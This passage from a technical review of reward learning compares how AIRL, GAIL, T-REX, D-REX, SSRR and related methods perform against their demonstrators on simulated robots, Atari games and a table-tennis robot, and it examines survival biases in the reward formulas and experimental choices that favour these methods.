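| Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 |

AIRL scored higher than the expert only on Half-Cheetah, by 1.6%, and Fu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs. On Ant it scored about a fifth less than the expert. They conclude that AIRL and GAIL both come close to the best possible result on each task. If so, this benchmark can't show whether AIRL can surpass a demonstrator, because the demonstrators were already close to optimal. With a state-only reward, the version that transferred to the disabled ant, AIRL scored less than half as much on Half-Cheetah as the main version did. Making a reward transferable can therefore lower performance in the original environment.

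A later benchmark found AIRL less reliable. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, describe a software library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, which they tested on five simulated robots. Every run had the same length, so a robot that fell over could not end its run early. The table gives mean returns with 95% confidence intervals, from five training runs each:

| Robot | Expert | AIRL | GAIL |
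|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 ± 110 | −110 ± 37 | 2126 ± 119 |
| Half Cheetah | 3465 ± 162 | 3444 ± 189 | 3010 ± 157 |
| Hopper | 2631 ± 19 | 2675 ± 24 | 2671 ± 27 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 276 ± 6 | 294 ± 2 |
| Walker | 2673 ± 112 | 722 ± 81 | 2643 ± 98 |

AIRL failed on Ant, where random actions score −356, and did badly on Walker. Gleave and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues used a custom version of Ant, which may explain why the two groups' results on it differ. On Hopper, both methods beat the expert by less than 2%.

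Not all the experts in this benchmark performed as well as possible. On Half Cheetah, the library's implementation of DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method of consulting the expert during training, scored 4172 ± 104, 20% more than the expert. AIRL and GAIL did not outperform the same expert. Gleave and colleagues do not explain DAgger's result, but learning the expert's usual response to each state may remove some of the expert's random errors.

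### Video games

Games are harder for adversarial methods because the discriminator has to classify images, and with few demonstrations it can memorise them instead of learning what good play looks like. Tucker and colleagues gave AIRL eight demonstrations by an agent trained on the true reward. With only the minimal changes needed to handle images, AIRL never did better than random play on Atari games.

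They then trained the discriminator on more of the agent's past behaviour, kept the mean and spread of the learned reward constant, and compressed each image into a short list of numbers before passing it to the reward network. On Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions played about as well as the expert. The larger training set for the discriminator helped most, and the compression made no difference.

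Enduro, an Atari racing game, was much harder. The expert scored over 400 points, the unmodified method scored zero, and the improved versions scored above zero but far below the expert. Agents trained with the improved versions learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, so the learned reward apparently reflected only part of the expert's aim.

GAIL did no better as a baseline in the T-REX and D-REX papers. In the T-REX tests, it scored below the demonstrations' average on all eight Atari games except Space Invaders. It scored less than one point on Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and lost 21–0 at Pong. Brown and colleagues had tuned GAIL on Breakout and Pong using expert demonstrations, so a lack of tuning does not obviously explain its failure on those two games.

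In the D-REX tests, which used somewhat better demonstrations for most games, GAIL came closer to the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues report these scores:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1524 | 2216 | 1778 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −3.4 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 737.5 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 554 |
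| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 364.8 |

Across the two papers, GAIL beat the average demonstration in three of 15 comparisons and never beat the best demonstration. Its actual record may be worse, because each score comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by true return.

These baselines were GAIL, not AIRL, and the researchers who ran them were proposing rival methods. They had less reason than GAIL's inventors to get the best out of it, so its failures should be interpreted with some caution. But Tucker and colleagues had similar trouble with Atari even though they were trying to make AIRL succeed.

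### The exception on Hopper

The T-REX paper also tested GAIL on three simulated robots, scoring each by how far it travelled. To vary the quality of the demonstrations, Brown and colleagues divided them into stages, and each later stage included better runs. For Hopper, the three stages contained the worst 9, 12 and 18 runs. GAIL received all the demonstrations in a stage:

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | GAIL |
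|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 7.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 8.42 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 26.28 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 8.09 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.99 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 12.63 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 5.84 |

On Hopper, GAIL travelled about twice as far as the best demonstration in the first two stages and 59% further in the third. Its best result was 79% of the 15.94 travelled by an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL also beat the best Hopper demonstration in the D-REX paper, which measured returns instead of distance, scoring 2700.2 against 1167.9. On HalfCheetah, it scored 85.2, less than half of the demonstrator's 187.7.

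These results contradict Brown and colleagues' general claim that such methods cannot significantly outperform the demonstrator. They are also more convincing than GAIL's failures because they count against the researchers' own argument. In the D-REX paper, GAIL even beat D-REX on this task.

GAIL's theory doesn't explain the result, since an agent that perfectly matched these demonstrations would earn their average. Averaging out the demonstrator's mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. A behavioural clone should also benefit from that, but in the D-REX tests the clone scored 943.8 on Hopper, below the demonstrations' average of 1029.1.

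### Rewards for staying alive

A likely suspect is the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that common formulas favour either long or short runs, whatever the demonstrations contain. As before, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator:

| Reward for each step | Reward at D = 0.2 | Reward at D = 0.5 | Reward at D = 0.8 |
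|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), the original GAIL formula | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| log D − log(1 − D), the AIRL formula | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| log D | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 |

Once a run ends, the agent in effect receives zero reward for every later step. The reward from GAIL's formula is never negative, so ending a run early never increases the agent's total reward and usually reduces it. If the robot falls over and its run stops, it loses the rewards it would have collected by staying up. Even an agent that copies the demonstrator perfectly loses reward by stopping early, because it earns 0.69 for each additional step at D = 0.5.

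Kostrikov and colleagues give an example of how this can stop GAIL from imitating. A demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the run ends. An agent takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. With a fully trained discriminator, D is 0.5 for moving from state 1 to state 2, zero for going back, and 2/3 for moving to the goal, which gives rewards of 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns a total of 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as one the demonstrator never takes, but the agent still gains from it because it can then repeat a rewarded step.

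This bias is harmful when the agent should finish quickly. In one of Kostrikov and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, and GAIL's formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations. The same bias is useful on Hopper, where staying upright is part of the task. They trained an agent there without demonstrations, using a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, so the reward was the same at every step. The agent still reached a return of about 1000, a third of the expert's, and beat a behavioural clone.

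The standard Hopper reward includes one point for every step the robot stays upright, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot could earn a return of about 1,000 by standing still for the whole run. This fits the idea that the robot learned little from the formula beyond how not to fall.

The survival bias alone cannot explain GAIL's success in the T-REX and D-REX papers. In the D-REX test, staying upright could have earned GAIL at most 1000 of its 2700 points, so at least 1700 came from moving forwards, which is more than the best demonstration earned in total. The T-REX tests measured only distance, so a robot that stood still would have scored close to zero.

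But the bias could have combined with imitation. If the demonstrator hopped forwards for a while and then fell, an agent that copied the hop and stayed up longer would travel further. The sooner the demonstrator fell, the more this could have added. Brown and colleagues say their robot demonstrations were 1,000 steps long, but not whether Hopper stayed upright throughout. If it did, GAIL could not have gained by staying up longer and must have moved faster than the demonstrator.

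Results from the other robots are mixed evidence for this explanation. HalfCheetah's runs never end early, so a reward for survival gives no advantage there, and GAIL did badly, which fits the explanation. Ant's runs can end early, but GAIL did badly on Ant too. Ant is a more complicated robot, so GAIL may have failed to learn to walk at all, in which case staying alive would not have helped it much.

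Kostrikov and colleagues' experiment shows that the bias exists on Hopper and has a large effect. The bias plausibly also helped GAIL surpass the demonstrations in Brown and colleagues' tests, but those tests used different demonstrations and a trained discriminator. A direct test would be to repeat those runs without early endings and check whether GAIL's advantage disappears. Gleave and colleagues did remove early endings from Hopper, and GAIL beat their expert by only 1.5%, but that expert was much better than Brown and colleagues' demonstrators, which left less room for improvement.

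In Atari games, an agent rewarded only for staying alive can surpass its demonstrator. As a check on D-REX, Brown and colleagues trained agents whose only reward was one point per step. These agents beat the best demonstration on three of the seven games, scoring 5583.5 at Beam Rider, 68.9 at Breakout and 17,073.8 at Q\*bert. They failed at Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can make a game last forever by doing nothing. GAIL scored only 0.3 at Breakout, so a reward formula that favours long games evidently doesn't guarantee good play when the discriminator's output keeps changing.

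AIRL would not necessarily surpass the demonstrations on Hopper as well. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell AIRL's agent from an expert, so most of the agent's rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents commonly learn to end the run early to avoid further penalties. The researchers correct both biases by treating the end of a run as an absorbing state and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the demonstrator rarely falls, the agent receives a low reward for falling, and if the demonstrator finishes quickly, the agent receives a high reward for finishing.

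### What half a million agents showed

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the reward bias on a much larger scale, training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying more than 50 design choices. Without absorbing states, GAIL's formula did much better than the others on the five tasks where bad behaviour ends a run early, which include Hopper. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage. The researchers conclude that without absorbing states, the bias explains much of what agents learn. This makes the explanation for Hopper more likely. However, their Hopper demonstrators were well-trained agents, and they did not examine whether the bias helps an agent surpass a poor demonstrator.

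With the bias corrected, AIRL's formula worked best with demonstrations by trained agents. GAIL's formula worked best with human demonstrations, which were available for two tasks: opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. People sometimes pause to think before they act, so standing still can be the most common choice in a state where another action is the important one. The people could also stop whenever they considered the task finished, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly.

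Orsini and colleagues suggest that GAIL's formula tolerates such mismatches better. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's formula gives an infinite penalty for visiting any state that the demonstrator never visits, whereas GAIL's penalty is always finite. An infinite penalty also makes it harder to surpass the demonstrator, because better behaviour may involve states that nobody demonstrated, as the fast route does for P.

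Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are too few to establish a general rule about human demonstrators. Still, the results from Fu, Gleave, Tucker and their colleagues all came from demonstrations by trained programs, as did the GAIL scores in the T-REX and D-REX papers. These results may therefore be a poor guide to how adversarial methods would perform with human demonstrators.

Human demonstrations also make it harder to say what surpassing the demonstrator means. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might reasonably stop a little earlier. An agent that opened it fully would score higher without necessarily doing what the person wanted any better.

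### Giving better demonstrations more weight

When demonstrations vary in quality, an adversarial method can improve by copying the good ones more closely. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that some of the demonstrated steps come from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. A person gives some of the steps a confidence score r, the probability that the step came from the optimal policy. If α is the overall share of optimal steps, then

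probability of a step under the optimal policy = r × (its probability in the data) / α.

Their first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored steps, uses it to estimate scores for the rest, and runs GAIL with each demonstrated step weighted by r/α. Their second, IC-GAIL, mixes the agent's behaviour with the non-optimal part of the demonstrations and trains the agent until the mixture matches the whole set. The agent can achieve this match only by supplying the missing optimal part. IC-GAIL needs no classifier to estimate scores. In their experiments, it learned more slowly than 2IWIL but eventually performed better.

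If P and Q provide equal numbers of demonstrations, 30% of the runs take the fast route. A judge who knows that only the fast route is optimal scores those runs 1 and the others 0. Each fast run then has a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the agent copies only those runs. It earns 9, compared with the demonstrations' average of 5.

With P's demonstrations alone, every confidence score is 0, so the method has nothing to copy. Ranking the same runs can still lead to the fast route, whereas confidence scores can only be used to select from behaviour that someone has demonstrated. In a longer task, an agent trained with confidence scores may still surpass the best single demonstration by combining good steps from several flawed ones, but it cannot learn a good step that appears in none of them.

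Scoring every step also takes expertise, though Wu and colleagues think that ordinary enthusiasts, such as basketball fans, have enough. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) introduces a method that learns the scores during training instead. One loss measures how well the agent imitates the demonstrations, weighted by their scores. A second measures the quality of the resulting agent, and the method uses it to adjust the scores. The method outperformed others in simulated and real environments, but it needs demonstrations that contain useful behaviour, and the agent must have the same dynamics as the demonstrator. It therefore doesn't suit demonstrations that a person gives with a joystick that restricts how the robot can move.

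### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to do without any scores or rankings. Their method, IRLEED, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. It extends maximum-entropy IRL by assuming that all the demonstrators share a true reward but differ in two ways. Demonstrator i has a bias εᵢ, which shifts the reward it pursues away from the true one, and a precision βᵢ, which determines how consistently it chooses actions that are good under the shifted reward. For a choice with no later consequences, the probability of action a is proportional to

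exp(βᵢ(r(a) + εᵢ(a))).

IRLEED estimates the shared reward, the biases and the precisions together, by finding the values that make the demonstrations most probable. A new agent can then pursue the shared reward without any one person's bias. In principle, this could correct consistent mistakes like P's, which ordinary maximum-entropy IRL copies.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains because the demonstrations do not determine how much of a demonstrator's behaviour comes from the shared reward and how much from the demonstrator's bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises their objective, but they note that other rewards do too. In the room, for example, with speed as the only feature and both precisions fixed at 1, the weights that best fit P and Q separately are −1.34 and 0.83. A shared weight of 1 fits both demonstrators if their biases are −2.34 and −0.17,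 and a shared weight of −1 fits them equally well if their biases are −0.34 and 1.83. One of these rewards leads to the fast route and the other to the slow one.

We need a further assumption to determine the shared weight. If we minimize the sum of the squared biases, the shared weight is the average of the two separate weights, about −0.26. The agent then goes slowly and earns 2. With two demonstrators like Q for every one like P, the average becomes 0.11, and the agent takes the fast route and earns 9. So under this assumption, estimating expertise works when most demonstrators are biased in the right direction, or when their biases roughly cancel.

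IRLEED gives more precise demonstrators more influence over the shared reward. This is sensible if bad demonstrators are mostly erratic, but precision measures consistency, not quality, so someone who makes the same mistake every time also gains influence.

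## How ranking-based methods perform against their demonstrators

In their inventors' experiments, the ranking-based methods T-REX, D-REX and SSRR usually beat even the best demonstration, which AIRL and GAIL seldom do. But most of the demonstrations were poor, and in many Atari games an agent can beat them just by staying alive. Other researchers' tests have had more mixed results.

### T-REX on Atari games

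Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. Each game had twelve demonstrations from successive stages of a PPO agent's training, in order of their true scores. A new agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table compares T-REX with a behavioural clone that, like T-REX, had no access to the demonstrator's actions. Both scores are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs:

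| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686.0 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Hero | 6,742.0 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 |

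T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The exception was Hero, a maze game in which T-REX scored zero. At Pong, T-REX beat the best demonstration but still lost to its opponent by an average of two points. Its very high score at Q\*bert came from a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained.

Brown and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on recordings of much better play than T-REX was trained on. In five games, the predicted returns kept rising with the true returns well beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, the two matched less closely, so the high score at Q\*bert is not good evidence that the learned reward was accurate.

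### Simulated robots and rankings by time

For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used the same stages of demonstrations as in their GAIL tests, with better runs in each later stage. They ranked the demonstrations first by true return and then by when the PPO agent had produced them. The table gives mean distances over five training runs:

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranking by time | Agent trained on the true reward |
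|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 182.23 |

With either ranking, T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration in every stage except the second Ant stage, where it fell far short. It also had little success in the first Ant stage, where it went three times as far as the best demonstration but less than 3% as far as an agent trained on the true reward. On Hopper, T-REX with the true ranking travelled nearly as far as possible in two of the three stages.

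In videos of HalfCheetah, T-REX appears to have improved on its demonstrations by learning to value speed, though the agent still moved much as the demonstrator did. The robot in the first stage's demonstrations mostly crawled, and the T-REX agent learned a similar but faster crawl. With the third stage's better demonstrations, it learned a nearly optimal gait.

Ranking by time cut the distance travelled in two Hopper stages by about 30% and made less difference for HalfCheetah. Brown and colleagues write that the agents trained this way outperformed GAIL everywhere except in the second Ant stage, but their results show that GAIL also travelled further in the third Hopper stage.

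### Human rankings and human demonstrations

Brown and colleagues tested how many ranking errors T-REX can tolerate by starting with the first-stage Hopper demonstrations in the correct order and repeatedly swapping neighbours. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs (about five of 36) were in the wrong order. This is a fairly easy test, because swapping neighbours mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality. It doesn't cover a judge who consistently ranks by the wrong criterion, such as how graceful a gait is rather than how fast.

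A tougher test used crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched pairs of the Atari demonstrations and chose the better player. Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game:

| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX with crowd rankings |
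|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy does not explain which five. On Beam Rider, 34 labels were correct and 20 were wrong, yet T-REX scored slightly higher than it had with the true ranking. On Enduro, 34 were correct and 24 were wrong, and T-REX scored almost nothing.

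Brown and colleagues then replaced the program's demonstrations with games by novice human players:

| Game | Average human demonstration | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275.0 | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 818.3 | 1,360 | 550.7 |
| Q\*bert | 439.6 | 875 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 290.0 | 470 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864.3 | 4,210 | 20,000.2 |

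T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of the five games and scored below the average novice in the other two. Brown and colleagues point out that both of those games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

The rankings of these human games again came from the true scores, and the crowd workers had ranked games played by a program. The experiments therefore never combined human demonstrations with human rankings, although T-REX is mainly meant to learn from people who can rank their own attempts.

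### D-REX without a ranking

D-REX replaces the judge with noise, and Brown and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. For each Atari game, a partly trained PPO agent supplied ten demonstrations. The researchers again report the best of three training runs, this time averaged over 20 trials. For comparison, the last column gives the scores of the agents that Brown and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive, with one point per step:

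| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX, average | D-REX, worst trial | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | – | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 2,916 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 62 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 152 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −21 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 7,675 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 800 | 1 |
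| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 575 | 624 |

D-REX's average score beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. In five of the seven Atari games, even its worst trial beat the best demonstration. Its gain on Seaquest was only 11%, but its scores were very consistent. On Hopper, its scores varied greatly between trials, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration on the Atari games other than Q\*bert. This figure isn't very meaningful, because it includes a 168% drop at Pong, where scores can be negative. Excluding Pong as well would roughly double the average.

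D-REX also had human help on the Atari games. Brown and colleagues added four runs per game in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below all the others. Without these runs, the agent sometimes stayed on the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. The ranking relied on the researchers' knowledge that doing nothing is usually a bad way to play, which did not come from the demonstrations or the noise.

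### How much comes from staying alive

D-REX outperformed the constant reward in every game except Pong, so it had learned more than a bonus for survival. But in some games the constant reward alone produced much of D-REX's gain over the average demonstration: 71% at Beam Rider, 57% at Breakout and 75% at Q\*bert. At Enduro and Seaquest the constant reward scored almost nothing, so D-REX's success there must come from what it had learned about good play.

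The T-REX experiments did not include this check, but the constant reward doesn't depend on demonstrations, so its scores are a useful comparison for T-REX too. They are higher than the best demonstration given to T-REX in five of the seven games that both sets of experiments cover: Beam Rider, Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider, the constant reward also outscored T-REX itself. The best evidence for T-REX on Atari therefore comes from Enduro and Seaquest, and from Breakout, where T-REX scored over three times as much as the constant reward.

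Rewarding survival may also explain the puzzling results with crowd rankings. T-REX's Atari rewards are always positive, so an agent collects more reward by playing longer, even if the reward function is poorly fitted. That could be enough in Beam Rider, where only 63% of the labels were correct. It doesn't help in Enduro, where the constant reward also scored nothing.

### SSRR on simulated robots

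Chen and colleagues compared SSRR with D-REX on three simulated robots and removed the survival shortcut. Ending Hopper and Ant runs when the robot falls would make any constant positive reward look nearly perfect, because a run's true return would be almost proportional to its length. They instead made every run continue to the end. In the table, percentages are relative to the average demonstration:

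| Robot | Demonstrations | Average | Best | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 (263%) | 1,619 (149%) |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 (292%) | 1,574 (139%) |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 (341%) | 2,185 (189%) |

Both methods beat the best demonstration on all three robots. The paper's introduction gives SSRR's improvement on Ant as 141%, but calculated from the scores, it is 241%. The 241% figure also agrees with the 199% average improvement that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere.

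The results for D-REX are valuable because they come from researchers promoting a competing method. They used their own demonstrations and found that D-REX surpassed the best one every time.

The demonstrators were weak, however. On Hopper and Ant, a robot can score about 1,000 by standing still, so demonstrations that scored 1,130 or 1,157 left a lot of room for improvement.

### Accurate rewards and good agents

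Chen and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward's predicted returns correlated with the true returns. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. To separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the fitting method, they gave SSRR and D-REX the same noisy runs, first from Noisy-AIRL and then from a behavioural clone:

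| Robot | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, clone's runs | D-REX, clone's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

SSRR normally uses Noisy-AIRL and D-REX normally uses a clone, so the first and last columns compare the methods as designed. SSRR's rewards were more accurate on every robot, but for different reasons. On Hopper, the better data mattered most, since both methods failed with the clone's runs and succeeded with Noisy-AIRL's. On Ant, SSRR's way of fitting the reward mattered more. With the same Noisy-AIRL runs, SSRR reached a correlation of 0.970 and D-REX reached 0.199.

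A high correlation does not guarantee a good agent, as Chen and colleagues found in their 2021 follow-up, which replaced SSRR's noise with deliberately handicapped AIRL agents:

| Robot and handicap | Correlation | Agent's score | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 1,246 |
| HalfCheetah, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 1,246 |
| HalfCheetah, penalty on weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 1,246 |
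| Ant, fewer demonstrations | 0.941 | 956 | 1,559 |
| Ant, smaller networks | 0.816 | 944 | 1,559 |
| Ant, penalty on weights | 0.741 | 952 | 1,559 |

On HalfCheetah, the agent trained on the most accurate reward scored over six times as much as the best demonstration. But an agent trained on a reward with a correlation of 0.936 scored less than half as much as the best demonstration, while SSRR's original reward, with a correlation of 0.941, had led to a score of 2,853. On Ant, all three agents scored about as much as a robot would by standing still, including the one whose reward had a correlation of 0.941. The correlation measures how well a reward scores a fixed set of recorded runs, but the agent can behave in ways that none of those runs contains.

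Chen and colleagues describe their best HalfCheetah agent as 415% better than SSRR. The two scores are not fully comparable, because they took SSRR's score from the earlier paper, which used a different demonstration.

### The table-tennis robot

The only test of SSRR on a physical robot used a Sawyer arm with seven joints. Chen and colleagues wanted the arm to return table-tennis balls with topspin, which makes a ball drop sharply after it crosses the net. A machine served balls at a fixed speed and angle, and two cameras tracked them. A person gave five demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. In these demonstrations, the ball barely cleared the net and moved slowly, with little spin.

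The researchers controlled the speed of each joint directly, so they could not create SSRR's noisy runs by replacing actions with uniformly random ones. They instead added smooth random disturbances to the joint speeds at nine levels, and performance clearly worsened between the lowest and the highest. The results were:

| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 123 | 107 | 162 |
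| Downward acceleration (pixels per second squared) | 319 | 331 | 364 |
| Score under SSRR's learned reward | 62 | 74 | 86 |
| Success rate | 5 of 5 | 20% | 75% |

SSRR's successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations, a statistically significant difference. Chen and colleagues also report 40% more topspin. The downward acceleration rose by only 14%, but much of that acceleration comes from gravity, which doesn't change, so the part due to spin must have risen by more. The higher score under the learned reward is weak evidence of improvement, because the robot trained to maximise that reward.

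The comparison of speed and spin covers only ten successful SSRR strikes, although the robot failed a quarter of the time. If each failure counted as a speed of zero, SSRR's average would be about 121 pixels per second, almost the same as the demonstrations' 123. Whether the robot surpassed the demonstrations' average therefore depends on how much a missed shot matters, and in a real match a miss would lose the point.

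It is also unclear whether SSRR beat the best demonstration. Chen and colleagues don't report the fastest demonstration's speed, and the demonstrations' speeds had a standard deviation of 37, so the fastest could have been close to SSRR's average. The advantage over AIRL is clearer, since AIRL learned from the same five demonstrations and succeeded only 20% of the time.

### Experimental choices that favour these methods

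Almost all the simulated demonstrators were partly trained reinforcement learning agents. For D-REX, Brown and colleagues chose snapshots that performed much better than random behaviour but much worse than a fully trained agent. This ensured that noise would make the clone worse and that the new agent had plenty of room to improve. They also already knew that a standard algorithm could perform much better on the task when given the true reward. Researchers would not have that assurance for a new task demonstrated by a person.

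T-REX's main results also depend on a perfect ranking, even of demonstrations that a person could hardly tell apart. With the more realistic crowd rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games instead of seven.

Reporting the best of three training runs raises the Atari scores further. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. GAIL's scores were also the best of three, so this affects comparisons between methods less than comparisons with the demonstrator. Choosing the best run also requires the true score, which an engineer who needs to learn a reward would not have. T-REX's robot results avoid the problem because they are averages over all five runs.

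Chen and colleagues used the true reward at a different point, to choose which learned reward to train an agent on. For each method and robot, they learned five rewards and picked the one that correlated best with the true reward. SSRR's five correlations were similar, with a standard deviation of at most 0.025, so the selection probably did not help it much. D-REX's correlations varied more on Hopper. They did not report how much the final agents' scores varied.

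T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward and don't indicate how uncertain it is, so an engineer could train an agent on a bad reward without warning. The *D-REX Project Page* describes a later extension, Bayesian REX, which estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards and can use it to rank candidate policies without their true scores.

### Tests by other researchers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) reports an early outside test of T-REX on runs from an agent that was still learning. T-REX recovered a good approximation of the true reward for Hopper but failed on Reacher, a simulated arm that must touch a target. The paper proposes a competing method, but describes the comparison as unfair because T-REX was not designed for this setting.

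In *SPLASH!*, D-REX had trouble with a longer game, a simulated version of capture the flag between two teams of boats. The researchers trained a clone on 50 games by a human player and generated noisy runs from it. D-REX's learned reward fluctuated so much that it gave little indication of when a team gained or lost ground. Part of the problem is the rule about when snippets may start, which suits games in which a player can only make progress, whereas a team in this game can also fall behind.

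SPLASH!'s own method tracked the game much better, but it had more information, because it used each game's score to discard pairs that the noise had ranked incorrectly. The researchers did not train an agent on either reward, so their experiment shows that D-REX's reward was inaccurate but not how well an agent trained on it would have played. Pan and colleagues also doubt that adding noise always makes behaviour steadily worse in complex tasks.

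The broadest of these comparisons comes from Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They collected 100 demonstrations for each task and averaged the results over three training runs instead of choosing the best. They also tested a version of T-REX whose reward combined features chosen by hand, such as a robot's speed and the angle of its torso:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with chosen features |
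|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 968 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |
| Lunar lander | 112 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Lunar lander, human demonstrations | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 |

Standard T-REX beat the average demonstration in three of the six tests, but it beat the best demonstration only on cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. With chosen features, T-REX beat the average demonstration in four tests and the best in two. AIRL beat the average demonstration only on HalfCheetah.

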